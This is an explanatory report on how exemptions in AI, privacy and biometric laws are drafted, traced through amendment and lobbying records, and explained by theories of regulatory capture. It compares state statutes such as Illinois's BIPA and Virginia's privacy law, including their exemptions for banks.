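# Industry exemptions in AI safety laws: how they are written and what they cost

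## What an exemption is and which records show how it was written

An exemption, or carve-out, is a clause or definition that leaves a company, a product, a type of data or a use outside the duties of a law. Laws on artificial intelligence, and on the personal data that AI systems use, contain many exemptions. Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), a company needs a person's consent before it collects a fingerprint or a face scan, unless the company is a bank. California passed the first general state privacy law in 2018. By July 2025 there were 19 such laws, all with exemptions tied to federal laws on banking and credit reporting, according to *Privacy Law Exemptions Often Let Data Brokers Off the Hook*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. Newer laws on AI itself exempt some developers based on size, release date or how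 they publish a model.

Some exemptions have an obvious reason. For example, a hospital that already follows strict federal rules on patient records may gain little from a second set. Others exist because an industry asked for them, and many probably exist for both reasons. The text of a law rarely shows why an exemption was included, so the law's drafting history matters too.

### Forms of exemption

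| Form | What falls outside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-level | A whole organisation, whatever data or system it uses | Virginia's privacy law leaves out financial institutions that a federal banking law covers |
| Data-level | Only data that another law already regulates | California's privacy law leaves out the bank's regulated customer data, but not the bank |
| Purpose | A use, such as security or fraud prevention | Virginia's privacy law does not restrict a company's efforts to detect fraud |
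| Definitional exclusion | A product or data type that does not fit a key term | BIPA's definition of "biometric identifier" leaves out photographs |
| Threshold | Anyone below a number | California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, covers only those whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations |
| Open-weight | Models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run | The EU's AI Act frees most open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties |
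| Grandfathering or delay | Products already on the market | The AI Act gives general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 two more years to comply |
| Deemed compliance | Duties that a company meets by obeying another law | In Virginia, parental consent that satisfies the federal children's privacy law also satisfies the state's |

The forms overlap. California's definition of a frontier model includes a minimum number of operations, which is both a threshold and a definitional exclusion. An exemption's form also affects how easy it is to notice. A legislator who searches a bill for the word "exempt" will find the clause on banks and miss the definition that excludes photographs.

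### Two federal laws that many exemptions refer to

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA) requires financial institutions to explain their information-sharing practices to customers and safeguard sensitive data, according to *Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act*, a page from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The act also limits when they may share a customer's "nonpublic personal information" with unaffiliated companies. According to an FTC guide, the term "financial institution" covers many companies not traditionally thought of as financial.

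GLBA lets states protect consumers more strongly, as *A Legal Guide to Privacy and Data Security 2026* (2026) notes, citing the act's clause on state law. A state that exempts every bank from its privacy law therefore does so by choice. Montana and Connecticut passed bills in 2025 to drop the entity-level exemption, according to the law firm Orrick's *Where is the GLBA Entity-Level Exemption?* (2025). *State Data Privacy Law Update* (2025), from the law firm Baird Holm, grouped them with California, Minnesota and Oregon, which leaves about fourteen of the 19 states with a broad exemption for the institution itself. Someone who browses a bank's website without opening an account, or who applies for a job there, usually hands over data that GLBA does not protect. State law still covers that data under a data-level exemption, but neither law covers it under an entity-level exemption.

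The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) plays the same part in health. It binds "covered entities" (health plans, clearinghouses that process health transactions, and most doctors and hospitals) and their "business associates", which are companies that need patient data to do a job for a covered entity, such as processing claims (*Who must follow HIPAA*, a government page). An organisation that fits neither definition does not have to comply, according to *Covered Entities and Business Associates*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services. A fitness app that collects heart rates directly from its users often fits neither. If a state exempts only HIPAA data, the app stays under the state law, but a looser clause that exempts "health information" in general could leave it under neither law.

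### Where a clause can enter a bill

Lobbyists can work on a bill from its drafting until after it passes, and each stage leaves different records. In California, lobbyists try to influence "legislative action", which the law defines to include drafting, modification, enactment and the governor's approval or veto, according to the Alliance for Justice (2023), which advises nonprofits.

A legislator's staff or the legislature's own lawyers draft the bill, often starting from another state's law or from wording supplied by a trade association or advocacy group. The first public record is the bill as introduced, with a date and a sponsor. Almost everything earlier is private. Wisconsin is unusual because its drafting office makes its file on a bill public once a legislator introduces it, and the file can include a lobbyist's emails. In other states, an exemption that was in the bill when it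 was introduced is the hardest kind to trace, because no amendment records its addition.

The bill then goes to committee, where members hear testimony and vote on amendments. Each amendment normally has its own text, date and sponsor. These amendments are the best record of how the bill changed, because anyone can compare the text before and after each one. Committee papers may also list who was for and against. California's committee analyses name supporting and opposing organisations, and Illinois lets people and groups file "witness slips" with their position. The sponsor's name can mislead, because a committee chair may offer an amendment that someone else negotiated, perhaps in return for an industry group dropping its opposition.

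Sponsors often combine their changes in one amendment that replaces the whole text of the bill. In Congress this is called an "amendment in the nature of a substitute", and in Washington State a "substitute bill". Comparing versions still shows that an exemption was added and between which two dates, but it can't tie the exemption to one legislator, because members vote on all the changes at once.

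Both chambers must then pass the same text. If the second chamber changes the bill, the first can accept the changes in a recorded vote, or the chambers can send negotiators to a conference committee. In Congress, the negotiators sign a report and attach a statement explaining what they agreed to. They don't normally publish minutes of the bargaining.

A governor can seek changes to a bill after it passes. In New York, governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it in the next session. A signing memorandum and a second bill, called a "chapter amendment" and numbered separately, then document the changes. The bill that first passed therefore does not show the final law. The process is more open in Illinois and Virginia, where governors can return a bill with proposed wording for legislators to vote on.

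In the European Union, the European Commission publishes a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, each adopt a position on it. Small teams from the three institutions then negotiate in closed meetings called trilogues, using a table with a column for each institution's text and a fourth for the compromise. The institutions' positions are generally public, so a reader can usually tell which of them wanted an exemption. The compromise column is harder to get while talks continue, although the EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that Parliament must in principle release it to people who ask. If an exemption is in the final law but in none of the three positions, it was added in the trilogue, and the published records don't trace it any further. Usually only leaks or later document requests reveal which government pushed for something inside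 the Council.

### What lobbying disclosures contain

Amendment records mostly list legislators, so researchers use lobbying disclosures to find companies. At federal level in the US, a lobbying firm must register a client who pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one contact with a covered official and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Registrants file a quarterly report, the LD-2, which lists subject codes, the specific issues, the lobbyists' names, and a good-faith estimate of lobbying income or expenses to the nearest $10,000, according to the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025).

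Lobbying reports should identify the specific provisions at issue. Under the guidance, a bill number alone is "not adequate", because a client may care about only one provision of a very long bill. The Clerk of the House's instructions for the form, *Page Two*, ask for the bill's number, title and specific sections of interest. They also tell filers to name only the chamber or agency they contacted, not the individual office, so the reports don't show whether a lobbyist visited the sponsor of an amendment.

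Actual filings are vaguer than the instructions. The *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, signed on July 20, 2026, lists twelve numbered bills and describes most of them as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which could mean any part of a bill about AI. These entries give no section number and don't show whether the company supported or opposed the bill. Two of the report's seven subject pages, for computers and for science, have the same list, word for word. This is still fairly informative for a lobbying report. In the U.S. Senate's database, an outside firm working for Meta described one of its trade issues as "No specific legislation".

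Spending on a particular bill is also hard to trace. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying that quarter, according to Quartz (2026), but a filer reports only one total, so no one can work out from it how much went to any of the twelve bills. Meta's $5.99 million and Google's $3.57 million, which Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported for the same quarter, cover child safety, energy and much else besides AI. The totals are also not strictly comparable, because companies can choose between two accounting methods. The lobbying act's method leaves out the cost of buying advertisements that urge voters to contact Congress, while the tax code's definitions require a company to include state and grassroots lobbying. Lobbying through trade associations is hard to trace to individual companies. A member must count the lobbying share of its dues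 in its own total, but the association files under its own name, and its filing does not name members that only pay dues.

No one checks the filings for what they omit, either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined 101 quarterly reports for its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026). It estimated that lobbyists could document the money in 94% of reports and all the subject codes in 87%, while 22% may have failed to disclose lobbyists' past government jobs properly. The reports did fairly well on accuracy, but the law does not ask GAO to check whether they cover all the lobbying that took place. The 12,391 cases that congressional officials referred to federal prosecutors for filing years 2016 through 2025 were about missing reports, not vague ones.

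US states differ a good deal:

- New York requires the bill number but not the lobbyist's position, and Reinvent Albany's *New Yorkers Don't Know if Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026), from a watchdog group, backed a bill to change that. Montana, Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin do require a position.
- Colorado lobbyists must report within 72 hours whether they support a bill, oppose it, want to amend it or are only monitoring it. Iowa requires the declaration before lobbying starts, according to the compliance firm MultiState.
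- Idaho comes closest to the clause, but only for spending bills, where lobbyists name the sections they worked on.
- California's form pairs a list of bills with a sum. In the specimen in the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), an association pays a firm $9,000 for work on three bills, with no split between them.
- Washington State's monthly reports include whom the lobbyist lobbied, as well as the topic, according to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission.

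Colorado's "amend" category is probably the most useful of these for tracing exemptions, because an industry that wants one often does not oppose the whole bill. But the report will not include the amendment itself.

The EU's Transparency Register records lobbying by organisation and year. Each entry lists the legislative files an organisation follows and its annual lobbying costs, which companies give in broad bands. The register covers drafting amendments for legislators, according to the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*. Registration is voluntary in law, but Commissioners and their staff may meet only registered lobbyists. Members of Parliament can still meet unregistered ones, which Transparency International EU criticises in *Who really has the EU's ear?*. The figures are self-declared. LobbyControl's *The EU corporate lobby league 2026* (2026) added them up for the 173 biggest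 corporate spenders and got almost €381.75 million a year, but this total cannot be broken down by law or article.

The bigger gap in the records is lobbying through national governments. A company can persuade its own government to seek an exemption, and that government can then argue for it in the Council. The register does not cover lobbying by national authorities, and whether the company's part is recorded depends on the country. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, some member states have mandatory registers, some have voluntary ones and some have none.

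### What each kind of evidence can prove

Suppose a privacy bill has no exemption for banks in January, a substitute in March adds one, and a bankers' association reports lobbying on the bill that quarter. The two versions show when the exemption was added, and the lobbying report shows that the association cared about the bill and was talking to the legislature. These records don't prove that the association asked for the exemption, and lobbyists for a consumer group may have filed an almost identical report.

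A letter, testimony or leaked email in which the association requests the clause would close that gap. The evidence is stronger if the request came first and the enacted wording matches it. Leaks have their own bias, since they expose only the companies whose emails got out and make the rest look uninvolved.

Even an industry request that matches an exemption does not prove cause, because the sponsor might have added the clause anyway. This may have happened with bank exemptions. Virginia exempts both the institution and its data, and most states that copied Virginia's law did the same, according to the National Law Review. Drafters in those states may have copied the exemption with the rest of the law, even if the local bankers' association truthfully reported lobbying on the bill. *What Bankers Need to Know to Comply with State Privacy Laws*, by the law firm Dinsmore, finds no discernible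 pattern in which states chose which form of exemption. Better evidence of cause would be a sponsor's own account of the deal, or a comparison of similar bills where the industry did and did not ask for an exemption.

Spending totals are the weakest evidence of how an exemption was written. Companies spend the most on the bills that threaten them most, so they may spend heavily whether they win an exemption or lose.

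## Why legislatures exempt industries: theories and their predictions

When a bankers' association lobbies on a privacy bill and gets its exemption, it may have succeeded because consumers weren't paying attention, or because it gave wording to a legislator who already thought banks had enough rules. The bill's sponsor may instead have added the exemption unprompted because federal law seemed sufficient, or conceded it to get the bill passed. Economists and political scientists have developed several of these explanations in detail, mostly by studying tariffs, licensing and pollution rules. The explanations differ on who gets an exemption, when the clause enters the bill and who asked for it, so amendment and lobbying records can help to choose between them.

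### Concentrated benefits and scattered costs

People who share an interest often do nothing about it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that this is rational. One consumer's letter to a legislator makes no noticeable difference, and the consumer benefits from a stronger law whether or not they write. In an industry of ten companies, one company's share of the gain can be large enough to justify paying for all the lobbying itself.

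Suppose an exemption saves each of ten banks $2 million a year and costs each of a state's five million residents $5. The residents lose $25 million in total and the banks gain $20 million. Every bank has a reason to hire a lobbyist, but hardly any resident will spend an evening fighting a $5 loss.

Olson noted that many trade associations are small. Of 421 in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A single very large company can lobby even more easily, because it is a "group of one" with nobody to coordinate. Large groups can also organise if they offer members something besides lobbying. The American Medical Association offered doctors medical journals and help against malpractice suits, so an exemption for doctors would not contradict the theory.

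Olson argued that business as a whole is a large group and has the same trouble organising as consumers do. It had failed to stop social-welfare laws and progressive taxation, while individual industries kept winning tariffs and tax loopholes. Exemptions fit this pattern well, since a legislature can pass a privacy law that most companies dislike and still exempt the few industries that organised.

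In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Industries want subsidies, fixed prices, limits on new competitors and curbs on substitute products. Politicians supply them because a legislator who refuses ten large industries faces ten well-funded efforts to elect someone else, while the voters who gain from each refusal barely notice it.

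Stigler tested this on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to them. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail journey was long (so trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Road safety does not obviously explain this difference. AI laws are worth checking for similarly odd distinctions.

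A second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, produced much weaker results. More than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and Stigler admitted that the results were not robust. An essay in ProMarket still recommends the article but lists overclaiming first among the article's five weaknesses.

Stigler's theory that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit does not easily explain exemptions, since an industry would not need to escape a law it had obtained for that purpose. The theory explains exemptions better when the exempt company's rivals stay under the law, because the exemption then gives the company an advantage over them.

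If Olson and Stigler are right, the exempt companies should be few, large or unusually well organised, and they should have asked for the exemption themselves. Whether another law covers the gap should make little difference. Exemptions should also be harder to win when the people they would hurt are organised. Veterinarians, for example, got licensing later in states with more livestock, where farmers had a reason to resist higher fees. An exemption that blocks lawsuits should likewise meet more resistance than one that only saves paperwork, because lawyers who bring consumer cases are organised and stand to lose money.

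### Lobbying as help for allies

In Stigler's account, an industry gives a party votes and resources in exchange for favourable policy. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff thought that real lobbying looked little like a purchase. They noted that lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. The sums are also tiny. One careful study found that farm groups "bought" votes by raising their contributions by $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill and $130 in 1990. Public-interest groups with no campaign money to offer get meetings too. Serlin and You (2026) similarly complain that research on trade policy still mostly models lobbying as an exchange of favours, which conflicts with much of the evidence.

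Hall and Deardorff start from legislators' shortage of time. Legislators care about many issues and have few staff, while a lobbyist knows one issue very well and can supply research, speeches, vote counts and draft amendments. A draft amendment is useful only if the legislator's staff also work on it, so the help acts like a matching grant and draws effort towards the lobbyist's issue. If the help required no such work, the legislator might spend most of the saved time on other things. Lobbying can therefore produce an amendment that might not otherwise exist, without changing anyone's mind.

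Under this theory, lobbyists help allies, above all committed allies with power over the bill, such as committee leaders. They leave opponents alone and rarely approach undecided legislators. They try to change minds only when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, which is uncommon according to the theory.

The theory implies that the legislator who proposes an exemption was friendly to the industry before the lobbying began. It predicts that the clause will enter during drafting or in committee, and that the legislator's wording or arguments will resemble the lobbyist's material. It also predicts that public-interest groups will help their own allies narrow the clause in the same way.

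This theory doesn't explain why a bill's sponsor would accept an exemption, though. The sponsor of a privacy bill is more likely to be an ally of privacy groups than of banks, so the banks' lobbyist would help some other member of the committee. The sponsor probably accepts the exemption as part of a bargain over votes.

The theory is also hard to refute from public records. It is consistent with a legislator who truthfully denies coming under any pressure, and with one who would have written the same exemption without help. Drafts and emails that show who did the work are better evidence than voting records. Hall and Deardorff don't regard the practice as harmless, because business groups can afford far more of this help than others, so policy can tilt towards them without any legislator acting dishonestly.

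### Why existing products get lighter rules

Grandfathering is common in pollution law. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict federal standards for new plants and no comparable ones for existing plants. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, gives three reasons why legislators favor this approach. Building pollution controls into a new plant is often cheaper, at least at first, than adding them to an old one. Changing the rules after a company has invested also seems unfair. Finally, existing companies have political influence that future ones lack.

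The political reason is an extreme case of Olson's argument, because the people who will bear the cost don't yet know who they are. In the 1960s, California car owners defeated a rule that would have made them refit their cars, but next year's buyers could not organise like that. Incumbents also gain if newcomers face higher costs. Environmental groups often support strict standards for new plants as a sign of progress, so they and the incumbents can agree on a law that exempts existing plants.

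Stavins uses a simple model to show why such an exemption tends to last. A company runs a machine until its yearly upkeep, which rises with age, equals the revenue it brings in. The company buys a new machine only if the machine's expected revenue, minus upkeep, covers the purchase price. A rule that applies only to new machines raises that price, so companies buy fewer until revenue per machine rises enough to make buying worthwhile again. The higher revenue also makes it worthwhile to run old machines longer.

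Something like this happened with coal. In *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues 2016), a panel discussion, the law professor Richard Revesz explained that many coal plants in 1970 were near the end of an expected life of about 30 years. But a new plant might need more than $100 million of equipment to clean its exhaust, and some of the old, exempt plants were still running 45 years later. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that the high cost of refitting explains such exemptions, but conclude that fairness does not justify unlimited ones. In a passage quoted in Huber (2011), *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, they read congressional records as showing that Congress probably expected the coal exemption to be temporary.

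An exemption that ends on a fixed date leaves little to argue about. The Clean Air Act instead required an old plant to meet the new standards once its owner modified it. Huber points out that this kind of trigger gives owners both a reason and a chance to avoid it, and power companies fought for decades over which repairs counted as routine maintenance. An AI law that covered an old system only after a "substantial modification" would invite the same dispute.

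The refitting argument is probably weaker for software that its developer updates every few weeks. It may still hold for duties such as documenting training data, if nobody kept the records. If cost is the reason for an exemption, we would expect it to cover only duties that are expensive to meet late, and to expire. If incumbents want protection from newcomers, we would expect them to be on record asking for an exemption with no end date and later lobbying to extend it. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of environmental cases, found that the practice removes the incentive to clean up before a law arrives, but can sometimes be the only workable mechanism.

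### Public-interest reasons

**Avoiding two regulators.** Legislatures may exempt an industry that another law already regulates, because a second law adds cost and perhaps conflicting instructions. This rationale depends on whether the first law imposes similar duties and whether anyone enforces them. In 1990 Congress partly exempted power plants from tougher rules on toxic air pollutants. William Bumpers, a lawyer on the coal panel who represented some coal plants, said many people assumed that a separate programme against acid rain would lead plants to install equipment that also caught toxic pollutants. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not issue lasting standards for those pollutants until 2012.

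The 1970 exemption for old plants may have rested on a similar belief. A Senate aide closely involved in the law later said that Congress expected general air-quality standards to cover those plants. Even if legislators sincerely expected this, there was still a gap. Some states did not enforce their limits, and courts extended deadlines for plants that missed them. In 2010 about 40% of Americans still lived in areas that failed at least one of the standards.

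If overlap is the reason, a data-level exemption is normally enough, and an entity-level one needs some further justification.

**Sparing small firms a fixed cost.** A $50,000 risk assessment takes 5% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $1 million, and 0.005% if it is $1 billion. The economist Sam Peltzman, quoted and summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), argues that even useful rules can favour large companies in this way. Drug approval costs weigh more on small innovators, and the US banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

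If compliance cost is the reason for an exemption, we would expect a threshold that applies in every industry and is based on ability to pay, measured by something like revenue or staff. We would also expect small companies or their associations to be the ones asking for it. But Stigler noticed that small companies also have more political influence than their output would suggest. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. A threshold for small firms can therefore also be a political favour, and compliance cost is a poor explanation for one high enough to exempt large companies. A size threshold also doesn't account for risk, since a company with ten employees can hold millions of face scans.

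A legislature may exempt some cases to keep a rule on the riskiest ones, and Bumpers defended the 1970 exemption partly on this ground. Requiring controls on every major source would have forced spending at plants that were not causing violations of the air-quality standards, and many such plants still had no controls in 2016. A compute threshold is based on a similar assumption, that the models trained with the most compute are the most dangerous.

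The exempt cases should then be the less harmful ones. Grandfathering often fails this test because older plants and cars usually pollute more than new ones. The drafters should also be able to cite evidence for where they drew the line, and a regulator should be able to move the line when the evidence changes.

**Winning enough votes.** Revesz said grandfathering helps to win the support of existing companies, "or at least to blunt the opposition". Bumpers thought controls on every existing plant would have been politically impossible in 1970. Revesz's co-author Jack Lienke replied that Congress passed the Clean Water Act a couple of years later with standards for existing sources, although they were weaker than those for new sources. The best way to check a claim that an exemption was necessary is to look for a similar bill that passed without it.

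This explanation and Olson's can describe the same event, in which an industry organises against a bill and the sponsor has to make a deal. They differ over whether the weakened law left the public better off than no law would have, or whether the sponsor gave away more than was necessary. The records should show an exemption added late, followed by an opponent's move to support or neutrality. A large majority in the final vote doesn't prove that the exemption was unnecessary, since the exemption may have produced the majority.

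### Predictions to check against the records

One exemption can fit several rows. A clause for banks might both avoid duplicate rules and win votes. The last column is usually the easiest to check because anyone can compare two statutes, although finding out whether a regulator enforces them takes more work.

| Explanation | Who is exempt | When the clause enters | Who asked | Does another law cover the gap? |
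|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated benefits | A few large or well-organised companies | Any stage | The exempt industry | Not necessarily |
| Help for allies | An industry that a legislator already favoured | Drafting or committee | A friendly legislator, with a lobbyist's material | Not necessarily |
| Protecting incumbents | Products already on the market, with no end date | Any stage, with later extensions | Incumbents | Often not |
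| Cost of refitting | Products already on the market, for a limited time | Any stage | Incumbents or regulators | Not until the exemption ends |
| Avoiding two regulators | Only the data or activity that the other law regulates | Often at drafting | Companies under both laws, or the other regulator | Yes, with similar duties that someone enforces |
| Sparing small firms | Companies below a size, in every industry | Drafting, or after cost estimates | Small firms and their associations | Usually not |
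| Riskiest cases first | Products or uses with little evidence of harm | Drafting, with later revisions | Regulators or outside experts | Usually not, but the harm should be small |
| Winning votes | Whoever could have blocked the bill | Late, before a difficult vote | Opponents, who then soften their position | Not necessarily |

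## Statute texts: exemptions in privacy and biometric laws

Biometric data are measurements of the body that identify a person. Only Illinois, Texas and Washington have a law specifically on biometric data, although more than 20 states also protect it in a general privacy law, according to *It's Just Math* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank.

### Three biometric laws

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) is the strictest of these laws. Before collecting a fingerprint, voiceprint, eye scan or scan of hand or face geometry, a company must explain in writing what the data is for and how long it will be kept, and get a signed release. People can sue for at least $1,000 if a violation was negligent and at least $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional.

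Four of the act's seven opening findings are about financial uses of biometrics, including the public's unease about linking them to money. Yet the act does not apply "in any manner" to a financial institution under GLBA or to its affiliates. It also exempts contractors while they work for a state or local agency. The health exemption is narrower and covers patient information and HIPAA data, not the hospital itself. The act excludes photographs but covers scans of face geometry, so judges have had to decide whether it covers software scans of photographs.

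The biometric section of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* dates from a 2007 act. It too requires notice and consent, but only for a "commercial purpose". Texas doesn't define that term, and the law firm Alston & Bird (2017) thought this left businesses uncertain. The exemption for banks is much narrower than in Illinois, covering only the voiceprint data they retain. A bank that scans customers' faces therefore needs consent in Texas but not in Illinois. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

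Texas has had two wider exemptions for AI since January 1, 2026. The first covers biometric data used to develop or train AI, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific person. The second covers AI systems for preventing fraud, harassment or any other illegal activity, even when they identify specific people. Most face recognition now runs on machine learning, so a Texas shop could probably scan every customer's face for known shoplifters without asking.

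The Washington State Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers* (2017) goes further on security. It exempts security uses whether or not AI is involved, both in a definition and in a separate clause. Alston & Bird pointed out that Illinois had cited the growing use of biometrics in "security screenings" as a reason to pass its law. Washington also excludes photographs and recordings together with any "data generated therefrom", which seems to put a face template made from a video outside the law. The law firm Hunton (2017) noted that Washington's definition of a biometric identifier doesn't mention face geometry, and suggested that this may have been a response to lawsuits in Illinois.

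The table adds the general privacy laws of Virginia and California.

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Exempt, with affiliates | Only voiceprint data exempt | Exempt, with affiliates | Exempt | Only GLBA data exempt |
| Health providers | Only patient and HIPAA data exempt | No exemption | HIPAA data and activities exempt | Exempt, with business associates | Mainly HIPAA data exempt |
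| Government contractors | Exempt while working for a state or local agency | No exemption | Only agencies exempt | Only agencies exempt | Only agencies exempt |
| Small firms | No exemption | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt below 100,000 consumers, or below 25,000 if data sales bring in over half of revenue | Exempt if under $26.6 million in revenue, 100,000 consumers and half of revenue from data |
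| Photographs and recordings | Photographs excluded | No exclusion | Excluded, with data generated from them | Not "biometric data", but may be personal data | Covered if a face or voice template could be extracted |
| Security uses | No general exemption | Exempt if done with AI | Exempt | Not restricted | Exceptions to some rights, such as deletion |

The Virginia thresholds come from the Code of Virginia's *Consumer Data Protection Act*, and the California thresholds come from the law firm Baker Donelson. None of the biometric laws has a threshold for small firms, perhaps because a fingerprint is equally hard to replace whatever the size of the company that loses it.

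### What is left inside Washington's "commercial purpose"

Washington's law restricts adding someone's biometric identifier to a database "for a commercial purpose". The definition of that phrase has four parts, each of which excludes something, so it is narrower than most people's reading, which would cover almost anything a business does.

- The purpose must further "the sale or disclosure to a third party" of the identifier. A shop that uses palm scans to recognise its customers and aim its own offers at them is therefore outside the definition, however much it earns from this.
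- The sale or disclosure must be "for the purpose of marketing of goods or services". Selling the scans to an insurer that uses them to set prices, or to a company that trains recognition software on them, is probably not marketing.
- The goods must be "unrelated to the initial transaction" in which the company got the identifier. A gym that takes fingerprints at the door could pass them to a seller of protein powder and argue that the two are related. The law has no test for this.
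- A "security or law enforcement purpose" never counts. Security includes preventing shoplifting and fraud, and also protecting "the security or integrity of software, accounts, applications, online services, or any person".

The remaining case is a company that collects identifiers to pass them to someone who will market unrelated products, such as a theme park that takes fingerprints at the gate and sells them to a car maker's advertising agency. Even the theme park doesn't need consent to collect the fingerprints, because it can instead give notice or offer a way to prevent later commercial use. It would normally need consent for the sale, but there are exceptions, including one for a buyer who promises in a contract not to disclose the data further or use it inconsistently with the original notice and consent.

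The definition of "enroll" narrows the law further. A company enrolls an identifier only if it converts the identifier into a template that "cannot be reconstructed into the original output image". Under a literal reading, a company that keeps raw fingerprint images has not enrolled anyone, although losing raw images is more dangerous than losing templates. A court might reject this reading.

The legislature's statement of intent described a much broader law, which would have required a business that collects biometric data about an identifiable person to give notice and obtain consent before enrolling the data or changing its use. The enacted duties don't require this of most businesses. The state has since covered some of the gap through its My Health My Data Act, in effect since March 2024, which includes biometric data in its definition of health data, according to the law firm BCLP.

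### A car dealer under two kinds of bank exemption

Suppose a car dealer arranges loans, services cars, tracks visitors to its website, and handles enough people's data to meet every state's size threshold. One person applies for a loan, another pays cash for an oil change, and a third browses cars online. The dealer's loan business makes it a financial institution, but of these three people, GLBA protects only the loan applicant's data, as MS Law Group (2025) explained using similar examples. GLBA also leaves out the dealer's employees and loans made for business purposes, as Zetoony notes in *Financial institution confusion*.

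Virginia exempts any "financial institution or data subject to" GLBA's privacy title, so its law doesn't cover any part of the dealership. The website visitor can't use that law to stop the dealership from selling their browsing history, and GLBA doesn't help them either. California exempts only the loan data. The state attorney general confirmed this when companies asked whether the exemption extended to institutions, their service providers or their sources of information, according to Kagan (2020). A California dealer can therefore refuse a request under the state law to delete the loan file, but must respond to the other two customers' requests.

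California's GLBA exemption does not extend to the statute's section on data breaches, according to Greenberg Traurig's copy of the law, *Sec. 15. Exemptions*. If hackers steal the loan applicant's details because of the dealer's poor security, the applicant may be able to sue.

The usual argument for exempting the institution is that sorting data is expensive. Under a data-level exemption, a bank has to work out where each piece of data came from before it can answer a request. Orrick says this sorting, called data mapping, was a significant investment when California's law passed, but suggests that institutions can reuse the work in other states. The argument is therefore weaker for banks that already operate in California.

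Some clauses also exempt a financial institution's affiliates. EPIC, an advocacy group, testified that this wording in Delaware's law could arguably exempt Apple, Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft entirely if one arm of the business received enough financial information from banks. This is an advocate's reading, but the wording is a risk even if no company has relied on it. The argument would be harder to make in Virginia, where the clause doesn't mention affiliates.

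An entity-level exemption also grows when a legislature adds duties to the law. Virginia has banned businesses from selling precise location data since July 1, 2026, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). Banks are exempt from the whole chapter of the code, so they appear to be exempt from the ban as well.

### How the bank exemption spread and then narrowed

The entity-level exemption is older than the general privacy laws. Illinois had it in 2008, Washington in 2017, and Nevada has a similar one in its law on online privacy notices. In March 2021 Virginia became the first state to follow California with a general privacy law, but unlike California it exempted financial institutions as entities (Morrison Foerster, *Financial Institutions Exempt from New Virginia Privacy Law*). Colorado passed a law with an entity-level exemption the same year, and most later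 states followed Virginia rather than California.

Oregon and Minnesota do not exempt every GLBA institution. Oregon exempts federally insured banks and credit unions, among others, but for other lenders it exempts only GLBA data. For licensed consumer lenders, that exemption also covers data mixed with GLBA data "so as to be indistinguishable" from it. Orrick found a similar provision in Minnesota for mortgage companies and certain other institutions that the state licenses or regulates.

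Montana then became the first state to remove a broad exemption by amendment, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Financial Institutions Must Know About Evolving Privacy Laws* (2025). The *Montana Code Annotated 2023* had exempted any "financial institution or an affiliate of a financial institution governed by" GLBA. SB 297 deleted this in 2025 but added an exemption for chartered banks and credit unions, and for affiliates and subsidiaries "principally engaged in financial activities". Orrick wrote that Montana and Connecticut kept only a data-level exemption, which leaves out the new clauses. Baird Holm read the Montana amendment as aimed at companies that don't take deposits, such as financial technology firms and nonbank mortgage lenders.

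SB 1295 narrowed Connecticut's exemption, as the state's attorney general had urged. A bank there now keeps its entity-level exemption only if it engages solely in financial activities, a banking regulator examines it, and it has a programme to comply with that regulator's rules on personal data. Perkins Coie's *Connecticut Pierces the GLBA Veil in Overhauling its Omnibus Privacy Law* lists car dealers, payday lenders, tax preparers, debt collectors and some travel agencies among the companies that lost this exemption. Visitors in Connecticut to a car dealer's website therefore gained rights over their browsing data when the change took effect in July 2026.

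Delaware followed on September 2, 2026, when the governor signed HB 380. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) names Connecticut, Montana and Oregon as the models for its treatment of financial data. The official synopsis on the legislature's website still gives a threshold of 15,000 consumers, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* reports 10,000 in the signed law, so the synopsis appears to be out of date.

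| State | Current approach in force | Exempt as whole institutions |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2020 | None under GLBA |
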